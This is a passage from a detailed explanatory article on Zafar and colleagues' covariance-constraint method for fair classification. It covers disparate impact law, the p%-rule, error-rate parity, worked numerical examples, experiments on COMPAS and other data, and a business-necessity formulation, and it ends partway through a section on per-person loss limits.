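# Fair classification under disparate-impact constraints: the 2017 method of Zafar and colleagues and its successors

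## Background: classifiers, groups and disparate impact

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that deals with programs that classify people, for example to decide which applicants to interview or which borrowers to approve. Researchers try to keep these programs accurate while limiting differences in how often groups, such as men and women, receive favourable decisions. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) showed how to limit these differences when training several common classifiers, by constraining an easily computed covariance. They took their goals from American discrimination law and their methods from convex optimisation.

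### How a classifier learns

Suppose a company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, and has records of several thousand past applicants. Each record contains features, which are numbers such as years of experience, a test result or the length of the longest gap in employment. It also contains a label *y*, which is +1 if the recruiters judged the applicant suitable and −1 if they did not. A binary classifier is a rule that takes a new applicant's features and returns one of the two labels. An output of +1 means a job offer, the favourable decision.

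The simplest such rule is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the applicant's score, written $\theta^T x$, where *x* is the list of features and *θ* is the list of weights. Applicants with a score of zero or more get the offer. The combinations of features that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more. The score's sign shows which side of the boundary an applicant is on, and its size grows with the applicant's distance from the boundary. Papers in this field therefore tend to use the score as the "signed distance", although the exact signed distance is the score divided by the length (Euclidean norm) of *θ*.

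Training means choosing the weights, and the obvious aim is to make as few mistakes as possible on the past records. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise, though, because a small change in the weights usually moves no applicant across the boundary. The count stays the same until a slightly larger change makes it jump, so an algorithm that works by following a slope downhill has nothing to follow.

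So practitioners instead minimise a loss, a smooth penalty that replaces the count of errors. Logistic regression, one of the two classifiers in the 2017 experiments, turns the score into a probability of suitability, $1/(1+e^{-\theta^T x})$. The loss for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its true label. For an applicant whom the recruiters found suitable, the loss is 0.13 at a score of 2, 0.69 at a score of 0 and 2.13 at a score of −2, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one. The support vector machine, the other classifier tested, uses a different penalty for the same purpose. A function that replaces a quantity because it is easier to optimise is called a surrogate.

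These losses are convenient because they are convex in the weights. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. If no small step from a point on such a graph leads down, that point is the lowest on the whole graph, and standard algorithms find it reliably. On a non-convex function, an algorithm may stop at a low point that is much higher than the lowest one, and where it stops can depend on where it started. Adding constraints to a convex problem preserves this advantage if any mixture of two permitted sets of weights is also permitted, a condition that is central to much of the work on fair classification.

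### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two ways an employer can discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It includes marking down women for being women, and deliberately using a stand-in, such as an applicant's neighbourhood, to keep out people of one race. Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. It arises when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others and the employer cannot justify the rule. For example, requiring ten unbroken years of employment may exclude far more women than men, but the employer can defend the requirement as a "business necessity" by showing that the job demands it.

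The technical versions are thinner. Call the recorded sex or race of a person the sensitive feature, *z*, with values 0 and 1 for two groups. In the computing literature a classifier is free of disparate treatment if its decision, given the other features, does not depend on *z*. Intent has dropped out, and Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, the longer journal version of the work, acknowledge as much: they leave aside the employer who hides behind a correlated feature, because such an intention is hard to detect. A classifier is free of disparate impact, in the same literature, if it selects an equal share of each group:

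$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid z = 0) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid z = 1)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the classifier's decision, and each side of the equation is one group's selection rate. This equality is also called demographic parity. The definition also leaves out whether a disparity is justified, so a lawful selection test can have "disparate impact" in the technical sense.

Avoiding the first problem does not always avoid the second. Suppose the company deletes the column for sex from its records, but its recruiters used to favour people with unbroken careers. Of every 1,000 applicants of each sex, 600 men and 300 women have one. A classifier that learns the recruiters' preference will offer jobs to 60% of the men and 30% of the women, even without the deleted column.

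The effect is just as clear in artificial data that Zafar and colleagues built for the journal version. They generated 4,000 people with two features each and assigned them to groups so that group and label were correlated. Logistic regression, using only the two features, was 87% accurate and selected 33% of one group and 74% of the other. When they strengthened the correlation, the selection rates moved apart to 21% and 87% but accuracy stayed at 87%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the disparity.

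The opposite remedy is to use the sensitive feature when making decisions and favour the group with the lower rate of favourable decisions. This equalises the rates but is disparate treatment by definition. It can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had refused to promote white firefighters because it feared a disparate impact claim. Zafar and colleagues therefore aimed to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

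### Ratios and gaps

No statute fixes how unequal selection rates may be. The usual yardstick comes from guidelines on employee selection that the EEOC (1978), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, applies together with other federal agencies. Under their four-fifths or 80% rule, the agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. (The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has since called the reading of the law behind these guidelines unconstitutional.)

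The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb about evidence, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If ten men and ten women apply and four men and three women get offers, the ratio of their selection rates is 75%, but one more offer to a woman would make the rates equal.

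Computer scientists kept the ratio and let the threshold vary. The p%-rule requires that the lower selection rate be at least *p* percent of the higher one. In the 2017 paper it takes this form:

$$\min\left(\frac{P(\hat y=1\mid z=1)}{P(\hat y=1\mid z=0)},\ \frac{P(\hat y=1\mid z=0)}{P(\hat y=1\mid z=1)}\right) \ge \frac{p}{100}$$

The rule takes the minimum so that it applies whichever group is disadvantaged. At *p* = 100, the rule is demographic parity.

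Many papers use the selection-rate gap instead of the ratio. The gap is the difference between the two rates in percentage points, and some papers call it the Calders-Verwer score. The two measures agree on what counts as perfect equality, but they can disagree about which of two unequal outcomes is worse. If one company hires 2% of female applicants and 4% of male applicants, the ratio is 50% and the gap is 2 points. If another hires 60% and 80%, the ratio is 75% and the gap is 20 points. The first company is more unequal by the ratio, even though the second company's gap is ten times as large.

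The ratio also depends on whether one counts offers or rejections. The first company rejects 98% of women and 96% of men, a ratio of 98%, and now looks almost blameless. The second rejects 40% of women and 20% of men, a ratio of 50%. The gaps are 2 and 20 points either way.

The gap and the ratio are both lower at the first company than at the second, so Zafar and colleagues' remark that a falling gap corresponds to a rising ratio is not true in general. On their two real datasets, though, both measures gave similar trade-offs with accuracy. The distinction matters when reading the results, because the 2017 paper mostly reports ratios and the journal version reports gaps.

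Neither measure is suitable for direct use in training. Both count the people on one side of the boundary, so, like the number of mistakes, they stay constant as the boundary moves and jump when it crosses a person. A limit on either one makes the training problem non-convex. The 2017 method uses a covariance as a surrogate for both measures, just as training uses the loss as a surrogate for error.

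### Equal selection or equal errors

Demographic parity does not depend on which applicants were suitable. Error-rate parity, a rival family of criteria, uses that information and requires the false negative rate, the false positive rate, or both to be equal across groups. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the classifier rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it accepts. Zafar and his co-authors call a violation of error-rate parity "disparate mistreatment".

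In the journal version, Zafar and colleagues use a small invented example from policing to distinguish the notions. Three classifiers each decide which of three men and three women to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Not being stopped is the favourable decision. Two of the men and two of the women are armed.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men stopped | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
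| Women stopped | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Armed men missed | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Armed women missed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Unarmed men stopped | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Unarmed women stopped | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Same decision for a man and a woman with the same other features | yes | no | no |

Classifier 2 stops men and women at the same rate and makes no mistakes about the men, but it stops the one unarmed woman and misses one of the two armed women. Classifier 3 equalises both selection and error rates, but only by deciding differently about a man and a woman whose other features match.

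Classifier 3 can satisfy both kinds of parity because the same share of men and women are armed. When the shares differ, the two conflict. If *b* is the share of a group that is suitable for the job, *t* is the share of suitable people whom the classifier accepts, and *f* is its false positive rate, then the group's selection rate is $bt + (1-b)f$. If *t* is 80% and *f* is 10% for both sexes, and half the men but only 30% of the women are labelled suitable, the classifier selects 45% of the men and 31% of the women. When *t* and *f* are equal across groups but *b* is not, the selection rates can match only if *t* = *f*, meaning the classifier accepts unsuitable people as often as suitable ones. The journal version credits Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan with the general result.

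Zafar and colleagues base the choice between demographic parity and equal error rates on whether the labels can be trusted. In recruiting, the label often records only an earlier recruiter's opinion. If that recruiter wrongly rejected women, the data record those rejections as correct, and error rates computed from the data will not show the injustice. Zafar and colleagues recommend demographic parity in such cases because it does not use the labels. Accuracy does use them, so any claim about how much accuracy is lost under demographic parity deserves the same distrust. They consider demographic parity misleading where the truth can be checked independently, as when a search shows whether someone has a weapon. A difference in selection rates may then reflect a real difference in qualification, and forcing the rates to be equal risks rejecting qualified people.

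The distinction between trustworthy and untrustworthy labels is sound, but many cases fall in between. Zafar and colleagues list loan approval and recruiting among the cases with untrustworthy labels. Yet a lender does find out who repays, though only among the people it lent to.

### Methods before 2017

There are three places at which to intervene: the data before training, the training itself, and the decisions afterwards.

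Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders changed the training data. Their 2010 method, as the journal version describes it, trains an ordinary classifier and then moves or duplicates records from the group with the lower acceptance rate until the disparity in outcomes is gone. In 2015, Michael Feldman and colleagues instead "repaired" the features so that nobody could predict the sensitive feature from the others, while keeping the data close to their original distribution. Any learning algorithm can use the data from either method, but the changes are not tailored to that algorithm, so the loss of accuracy is hard to foresee and the disparity may survive on new data. When Zafar and colleagues tested the Kamiran and Calders method, it never reached a ratio of 80%.

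In 2011, Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues changed the training by adding a penalty to the loss of logistic regression. The penalty is on the mutual information between the decision and the sensitive feature, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Richard Zemel and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2013. Their method learns a new representation of each person together with the classifier. It trains the representation to equalise outcomes, allow a good reconstruction of the original data and still predict the label. The optimisation problem is not convex, and the user has to choose the size of the representation more or less arbitrarily.

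Interventions in the decisions usually set a separate score threshold for each group, with a lower one for the disadvantaged group. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed this in 2016 to equalize error rates across groups. The method requires knowing the sensitive feature of every new applicant.

The following comparison draws on the one in the 2017 paper.

| Method | Decides without the sensitive feature | Limits unequal selection | Handles several sensitive features, or more than two groups | Works with |
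|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders, 2010 | yes | yes | no | any classifier that computes a score |
| Kamishima and colleagues, 2011 | no | yes | no | logistic regression |
| Zemel and colleagues, 2013 | yes | yes | no | logarithmic loss |
| Feldman and colleagues, 2015 | yes | yes | yes | any classifier, numerical features only |
| The covariance method, 2017 | yes | yes | yes | any convex margin-based classifier |

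Zafar and colleagues describe earlier methods as limited to a few kinds of classifier, limited to one sensitive feature with two values, or unable to remove disparate treatment and disparate impact together. Their own comparison is more favorable, since it shows only two shortcomings in Feldman's method. The method handles only numerical features, and it offers no way to fix the accuracy first and then minimize disparity, which no earlier method offered either. In 2016, Gabriel Goh and colleagues had already built constraints for several sensitive features into training, but only for the ramp loss, which is not convex.

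## The covariance constraint of 2017

As Zafar and colleagues point out, the p%-rule is hard to impose directly during training, because selection rates change only in jumps and the weights that satisfy the rule do not form a convex set. An example with four applicants shows the second problem. Each applicant has two features, with values (3, −1) and (−1, 3) for the two men and (1, −3) and (−3, 1) for the two women. A classifier that puts a weight of 1 on one feature and ignores the other selects one man and one woman, whichever feature it uses, and so satisfies demographic parity exactly. Averaging these two classifiers gives a weight of ½ on each feature. Both men then score 1 and are selected, while both women score −1 and are rejected, so the average of two classifiers that satisfy the rule can produce the largest possible disparity.

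### From selection rates to mean scores

A group's selection rate is an average. Count 1 for each member whose score is zero or more, count 0 for everyone else, and divide by the size of the group. The 2017 method puts the score itself in place of the 1 or 0, a substitution that *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) classes as a linear relaxation. Zafar and colleagues express the result as the covariance between the sensitive feature and the score, here called the boundary covariance:

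$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,\theta^T x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,\theta^T x_i$$

*N* is the number of people in the training data, $z_i$ is 0 or 1 according to person *i*'s group, and $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_i$, which equals the share of people in group 1. A covariance normally multiplies two deviations from the mean. This formula needs only one because the deviations $z_i-\bar z$ add up to zero, so subtracting the mean score from every score would not change the covariance.

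The sum becomes easier to read if one splits it by group. Write $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_0$ for the two groups' mean scores. Group 1 has $N\bar z$ members, each with a deviation of $1-\bar z$, and group 0 has $N(1-\bar z)$ members, each with a deviation of $-\bar z$. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[(1-\bar z)\,N\bar z\,\bar s_1-\bar z\,N(1-\bar z)\,\bar s_0\Big]=\bar z(1-\bar z)(\bar s_1-\bar s_0)$$

The boundary covariance is the difference between the groups' mean scores, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the groups' relative sizes. The factor is 0.25 when the groups are the same size and 0.09 when one of them makes up a tenth of the data.

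Suppose five men have scores of 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and five women have scores of 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1 and −1. The men average 0.8 and the women −0.6, a difference of 1.4, so the boundary covariance is 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35. Four of the men and one of the women score at least zero, so the selection rates are 80% and 20%.

Equal selection rates do not guarantee a covariance close to zero, although Zafar and colleagues write that they do in a large enough sample. Adding 1.5 to all ten scores gives everyone an offer, but the covariance is still 0.35. In the example with four applicants, it is 0.5 for both of the classifiers with exactly equal selection rates. The claim does hold if the scores have the same distribution in both groups, but this is a far stronger condition than equal selection rates. A tight limit on the covariance can therefore rule out classifiers that satisfy demographic parity.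 Zafar and colleagues do acknowledge that the covariance can be zero when selection rates are unequal, and they call it a proxy for that reason.

### The training problem

With the covariance in place of the ratio, training becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & L(\theta)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & -c\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,\theta^T x_i\ \le\ c\end{aligned}$$

where *L* is the classifier's usual loss and *c* is a limit that the user chooses. The limit applies on both sides so that neither group's mean score can run too far ahead of the other's. For logistic regression, the loss is the one from the previous section, added up over the training data:

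$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\theta^T x_i}\right)$$

The sensitive feature appears only in the constraint. The employer must know the sex of past applicants to train the classifier, but the result is a list of weights for the other features, so it can score a new applicant without knowing their sex. The method therefore avoids disparate treatment in the technical sense while limiting disparate impact.

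The problem is convex because the covariance is linear in the weights. Collecting the terms gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,\theta^T x_i=\theta^T v,\qquad v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,x_i$$

and the program can compute *v* once, before training starts. The permitted weights fill the space between two parallel flat surfaces, and any mixture of two points in that space is also in it. Zafar and colleagues attribute the convexity of the covariance to the fact that the distance to the boundary is a convex function of the weights. Convexity of the distance would not be enough. The deviation $z_i-\bar z$ is negative for everyone in group 0, and multiplying a convex function by a negative number turns the bowl upside down. Linear functions survive this, but the functions that later turned up in the extension to error rates do not.

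By the same derivation as before, the vector *v* is $\bar z(1-\bar z)$ times the difference between the average features of group 1 and those of group 0. At *c* = 0, the constraint requires the classifier to give the average man and the average woman the same score.

In the earlier hiring example, 60% of the men and 30% of the women had an unbroken career. If that is the only feature, *c* = 0 forces its weight to zero, and the classifier makes the same decision about everyone. Suppose the company also has a test on which women score 0.1 higher on average. The classifier can now use both features, provided the weight on the test is three times the weight on the unbroken career, since 0.3 × 1 = 0.1 × 3. The method can therefore keep a feature correlated with sex by balancing it against another that favours the other group.

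Because the problem is convex, a standard solver finds its true minimum, so no other set of weights that meets the covariance limit has a lower training loss. But the loss is only a surrogate for the number of mistakes, and the covariance for the gap in selection rates, so a different classifier might make fewer mistakes at the same selection rates. In an early draft of the paper, Zafar and colleagues claimed optimal accuracy under the constraints. In the published version, they claim only that their solutions are Pareto optimal in covariance and loss, meaning that neither can be improved without worsening the other.

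### What a value of *c* means

Halving all the weights in the example with ten applicants halves every score and lowers the covariance from 0.35 to 0.175. No score changes sign, so the classifier still selects 80% of the men and 20% of the women. With a limit of 0.2, the original classifier would violate the constraint and the rescaled one would satisfy it, although they make identical decisions. The limit *c* therefore has no fixed relation to selection rates.

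The loss partly limits how far training shrinks the weights. If a suitable applicant's score falls from 2 to 1, the logistic loss for that applicant rises from 0.13 to 0.31, so shrinking the weights tends to raise the total loss when most of the classifier's decisions are right. Under a moderate limit, training can still meet the constraint partly by shrinking the weights, which makes the classifier less confident, and partly by turning the boundary, which changes who gets an offer. Zero is the only limit whose meaning does not depend on the scale of the scores, and at *c* = 0 shrinking the weights does not help, because halving a non-zero covariance does not make it zero.

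Dividing each score by the length of *θ* would remove the scale and give the exact distance to the boundary. The constraint would then be $|\theta^T v|\le c\lVert\theta\rVert$, and the permitted weights would no longer form a convex set, because two long weight vectors can both satisfy this condition while their average, which is shorter, does not. The method relies partly on using the raw score instead of the distance, which keeps the set convex.

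In their 2017 experiments on two real datasets, Zafar and colleagues first train a classifier without a constraint and record the covariance, *c*\*. They then retrain it repeatedly with *c* = *ac*\*, lowering *a* from 1 to 0. An employer aiming for a ratio of 80% has to train such a series, measure the selection rates of each classifier and pick one that passes. Zafar and colleagues observed that the ratio rose as the covariance fell on both datasets, but they know of no formula that converts a covariance into a ratio. They expect any such relation to depend on both the classifier and the data.

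### A price instead of a limit

One can also put a price on covariance. If the unconstrained classifier favours group 1, so that its covariance is positive, the penalty form is

$$\text{minimise}\quad \frac{1}{N}L(\theta)+\lambda\,\theta^T v$$

For a convex problem of this kind, every limit *c* that restricts the solution has a matching price *λ*, and the constrained solution also minimises the penalised objective. Lower limits go with higher prices. (If the unconstrained classifier favours group 0, the penalty has a minus sign.)

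The penalty form makes it possible to work out which decisions the proxy leads to under ideal conditions. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, analysed it for logistic regression with unlimited data and a score that may be any function of the features, not just a linear one. Let *η*(*x*) be the probability that a person with features *x* is suitable, and *q*(*x*) the probability that this person belongs to group 1. The best score then leads to an offer exactly when

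$$\eta(x)>\tfrac12+\lambda\,\big(q(x)-\bar z\big)$$

If the two groups are equally large and the penalty weight is 0.5, an applicant whose features indicate a 90% chance of belonging to group 1 is accepted only with at least a 70% chance of being suitable. For an applicant with a 10% chance of belonging to group 1, the threshold is 30%.

This rule also minimises half the error rate plus $\lambda\bar z(1-\bar z)$ times the amount by which group 1's selection rate exceeds the other group's. With a flexible enough score, then, penalising the difference in mean scores leads to the same decisions as penalising the difference in selection rates with the same weight. This argument defends the proxy better than anything in the 2017 paper, but it has limits. A linear score may be unable to express the ideal rule, and the value of $\lambda$ that brings the covariance to zero need not equalise the selection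 rates.

The result also fails if the penalty weight *λ* is too high. The same applicant with a 90% chance of belonging to group 1 might have only a 10% chance of being suitable. Once *λ* exceeds 0.25, each further reduction in this applicant's score lowers the penalty by more than it raises the loss, so the objective keeps falling and has no minimum. The highest safe *λ* depends on the most extreme people in the data. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, it was 1.18. Decisions stayed close to the ideal below that value and became much worse above it. Song and colleagues had to limit each simulated feature to a bounded range, because otherwise the highest safe *λ* would have been zero.

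The original constrained form cannot diverge like this, because its loss is never negative and the covariance must stay between −*c* and *c*. Squaring the covariance in the penalty also prevents divergence and keeps the problem convex. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this squared form in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction* to train classifiers on data that arrive one record at a time.

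### Support vector machines and curved boundaries

The same two inequalities can constrain a support vector machine. In its linear form, the machine minimises the squared length of *θ* plus a penalty for each person on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Because the inequalities are linear, the problem remains a quadratic program, a standard kind of convex problem.

A kernel support vector machine can draw curved boundaries. It uses a kernel, a function $k(x_j,x)$ that measures how similar two people are, and scores a new person by similarity to the people in the training data:

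$$d_\alpha(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,y_j\,k(x_j,x)$$

Training now chooses one number $\alpha_j$ for each training record, in place of one weight for each feature. The score bends with the features but is still linear in these numbers, and so is its covariance with *z*. The problem becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \tfrac12\,\alpha^T G\alpha-\sum_{i}\alpha_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad & 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\qquad \sum_{i}\alpha_i y_i=0,\\ & -c\le\frac1N\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\alpha(x_i)\le c\end{aligned}$$

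with $G_{ij}=y_iy_jk(x_i,x_j)$. Without the last line, this is the usual training problem for a kernel machine, known as the dual. Zafar and colleagues add their constraint to the dual directly. If one put the constraint into the original problem and derived the dual from there, the score would gain an extra term for the constraint. Their version is convex and practical, but it solves a different problem, so the guarantee about loss and covariance does not carry over to it automatically.

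### The rotation experiment

The artificial data with 4,000 people described earlier shows most clearly what the constraint does. People with the label +1 cluster around the point (2, 2), and those with the label −1 cluster around (−2, −2). Zafar and colleagues assigned the groups by rotating each person's features around the origin. The more the rotated point resembled the positive cluster rather than the negative one, the more likely the person was to be in group 1. Without rotation, the features would predict group in the same way they predict label. Rotating by 22.5 degrees gives a stronger correlation between group and label than rotating by 45 degrees.

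They then retrained the logistic regression with two successively lower limits on the covariance.

| Classifier | Accuracy, weaker correlation | Selected, group 0 and group 1 | Accuracy, stronger correlation | Selected, group 0 and group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 87% | 33% and 74% | 87% | 21% and 87% |
| Higher limit | 82% | 44% and 62% | 71% | 38% and 62% |
| Lower limit | 74% | 50% and 51% | 60% | 47% and 46% |

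The constraint rotated the decision boundary, and the rotation was larger when the covariance limit was lower or the correlation was stronger. In effect, this reversed the rotation that had produced the disparity. Zafar and colleagues point out that they had designed the data to make this possible.

Making selection rates nearly equal reduced accuracy by 13 points at the weaker correlation and 27 at the stronger one. Half of the labels are positive, so the 60% accuracy left at the stronger correlation is not far above random guessing. There, most of the information the features carry about the label is also information about the group, and little of it remains usable once the mean scores are nearly equal. At the weaker correlation, lowering accuracy by the first 5 points narrowed the selection-rate gap by 23 points, but lowering it by another 8 narrowed the gap by only 17. The intermediate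 classifier had a selection-rate ratio of 71%, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

A similar experiment tested the kernel machine on data with two clusters for each label. Without a constraint, it was 94% accurate. It selected 28% of one group and 66% of the other at the weaker correlation, and 11% and 85% at the stronger one. With *c* = 0, the boundary took a completely different shape. At the weaker correlation, accuracy fell to 83% and the selection rates were 55% and 57%. At the stronger one, accuracy fell to 56% and the rates were still 8 points apart, at 45% and 37%.

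### Several groups and several features

If there are several sensitive features, such as sex and race, each gets its own pair of inequalities. A feature with *k* values becomes *k* yes-or-no features, one for each value, each with its own pair. All the inequalities are linear, so the problem stays convex. The early draft also allowed numerical sensitive features such as salary, for which the covariance formula needs no change.

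Shi and colleagues state that, for any number of groups, the covariance between the score and membership in a group equals the group's share of the population times the difference between its mean score and the overall mean. If all these covariances are zero, every group has the same mean score.

The share in this formula makes small groups hard to protect. When Zafar and colleagues constrained race in the Adult data, a set of American census records they used to predict income, the selection rates of most racial groups became nearly equal. The exception was the group recorded as "Other", which had 353 people out of 45,222. Zafar and colleagues explain that this was too few to estimate the covariance reliably. Using the same limit for every group would also constrain small groups less. A limit of *c* allows the mean scores of two equal halves of the population to differ by 4*c*, but it allows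 a difference of about 130*c* between a group of 353 and everyone else in these data. Zafar and colleagues avoid this by setting each group's limit relative to its own starting covariance.

This problem is worse with the squared penalty in Shi and colleagues' method, which weights each group by the square of its share. In the Adult data, a given gap between a group's mean score and the overall mean would add about 12,000 times as much to the penalty if the group were white people as it would if the group were the people recorded as "Other".

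Separate constraints for sex and race can also hide a disparity between combinations of the two. Suppose there are four equally large groups, where white men and black women each have a mean score of 1, and black men and white women each have a mean score of −1. Men and women then both average zero, as do black and white people, so both covariances are zero despite the gap between the groups. This is known as fairness gerrymandering. The journal version proposes a separate constraint for every combination. With two sexes and the five racial categories in the Adult data, that makes ten groups, and the smallest are even smaller than the groups that already caused problems.

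### Equal error rates

The same idea can serve error-rate parity, which Zafar and his co-authors prefer when the labels are trustworthy. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, introduced this extension, and the journal version of 2019 corrects and expands it. It replaces the score in the covariance with

$$g_\theta(y,x)=\min(0,\;y\,\theta^T x)$$

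The product of label and score is positive when the classifier is right, so *g* is zero for every correct decision. For a mistake, *g* is minus the absolute value of the score. For example, an unsuitable applicant with a score of 0.5 is a false positive with a *g* of −0.5. The method limits the difference in false positive rates using the covariance between *z* and *g* among people whose true label is −1, and the difference in false negative rates using the same covariance among people whose true label is +1.

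The correction is to average only over people with the relevant label. The first version averaged over everyone, which goes wrong when the groups have different shares of positive labels. In the COMPAS data, discussed below, 48% of the black defendants and 61% of the white ones did not reoffend. Even if *g* had the same average among the non-reoffenders of both races, its average over all defendants would differ by race, and the covariance would not be zero. Forcing it to zero would then leave the false positive rates unequal.

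This constraint is not convex. As a function of the weights, *g* is the minimum of two linear functions, so it is concave, meaning its graph curves the opposite way from a bowl. Zafar and colleagues mistakenly call it convex. The covariance adds *g* for one group and subtracts it for the other, so the result is neither convex nor concave. They use a convex-concave solver by Xinyue Shen and colleagues. Solvers of this type replace the parts that break convexity with straight-line approximations at the current weights, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat from the new solution. This usually works well in practice, but it can stop at a solution that is not the best one, so the guarantee about loss and covariance no longer holds.

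Reducing the gap between groups in one kind of error can widen the gap in the other. On one artificial dataset, logistic regression was 81% accurate but had higher false positive and false negative rates for group 0 than for the other group. When Zafar and colleagues limited the difference in false negative rates, those rates became 13% for group 0 and 12% for the other group, but the false positive rate rose from 30% to 69% for group 0 and fell from 7% to 5% for the other group. When they limited both differences, the classifier gave nearly everyone the positive label, and accuracy fell to 58%.

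The best-known test uses data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected records on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and Zafar and colleagues used about 5,300 of them to predict reoffending within two years. The label +1 means that the person reoffended, so false positives are the errors that harm defendants. Without constraints, logistic regression was 66.4% accurate. It wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 17% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it missed 32% of the black defendants and 61% of the white ones.

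With limits on both error rates, the differences shrank from 18 and 29 points to 2 and 3 points, and accuracy fell to 65.4%. Limiting just one of the rates gave an accuracy of 65.3% or 65.6%. The loss of accuracy was small, but these classifiers used race as a feature when deciding about each defendant, which is disparate treatment.

Records of police stops in New York suggest that a constrained classifier can lose much more accuracy when it cannot use race. On a sample with equal numbers of people with and without weapons, unconstrained logistic regression was 75.1% accurate, and its false positive rates for black and white people differed by 27 points. A constrained classifier that could use race cut the difference to 8 points and was 72.7% accurate. One that could not use race cut it to 6 points but was only 63.3% accurate.

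## Business necessity: the least disparity a given accuracy allows

Limiting a disparity first can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did with the New York police records. Few companies would accept such a loss, and American law does not always require them to. An employer can defend a practice with unequal effects as a business necessity, and Zafar and colleagues designed a second version of their method around this defence. It limits the loss of accuracy and makes the disparity as small as that limit allows.

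### The steps of a claim

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, a claim has had three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice disadvantages a group. The employer can then defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that would serve the employer's interests with less disparity.

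Suppose the hiring company selects people with unbroken careers, and as a result 60% of men and 30% of women get offers. A rejected woman sues and points to those rates. The company produces records showing that people with unbroken careers do the job better. She replies that a work test predicts performance equally well and would select 50% of men and 45% of women. If the company refuses to switch to the test, it can lose the case even though its own rule is related to the job.

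Lawyers have long disagreed about how much the second step requires. On the broadest reading described in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), any policy that raises profits is a necessity, because it helps the firm avoid decline and bankruptcy.

Zafar and colleagues read the business necessity doctrine as requiring the employer to ensure the least disparity its performance requirements allow. Under Title VII, the employer's burden is lighter, because the plaintiff must find the less discriminatory alternative. Their reading is closer to practice in lending. According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), regulators may ask a lender for evidence that its model is the least discriminatory of those that provide sufficient value, which generally means profit. A bank that discovers a less discriminatory model while preparing its defence must use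 it.

### The reversed problem

The second version swaps the objective and the constraint:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,\theta^T x_i\right|\\ \text{subject to}\quad & L(\theta)\le(1+\gamma)\,L(\theta^*)\end{aligned}$$

Here *θ*\* denotes the weights that training finds without any fairness constraint, and *γ* is the fraction of extra loss the employer will tolerate. A *γ* of 0.05 allows the loss to be up to 5% above its minimum. The problem is still convex, because the absolute value of a linear function is convex and so is the set of weights whose loss stays below a given level.

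For a given dataset, both versions produce the same range of classifiers and differ only in which number the employer sets. If the reversed problem with *γ* = 0.05 ends at a covariance of 0.1, then minimising the loss with a limit of *c* = 0.1 gives the same result. Once *γ* is large enough to bring the covariance to zero, raising it further allows many classifiers to tie at zero, and the solver may return one that is less accurate than necessary.

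For logistic regression, setting *γ* = 0 leaves the covariance unchanged, although Zafar and colleagues write that it gives maximum fairness with no loss in accuracy. Suppose two sets of weights tied for the lowest loss but gave the training records different scores. Because the logistic loss curves upwards everywhere, the weights halfway between them would have an even lower loss, which is impossible. Every optimal solution therefore gives the training records the same scores, and so the same covariance.

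The first small increases in *γ* reduce the covariance the most. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the optimal parameters, so the reduction in covariance is at first roughly proportional to the square root of *γ*. Allowing 1% of extra loss therefore achieves about half the reduction that 4% does.

### A limit for each person

A limit on the total loss does not control who pays for the reduction in disparity. Since the total is a sum over people, Zafar and colleagues also propose limiting each person's loss separately:

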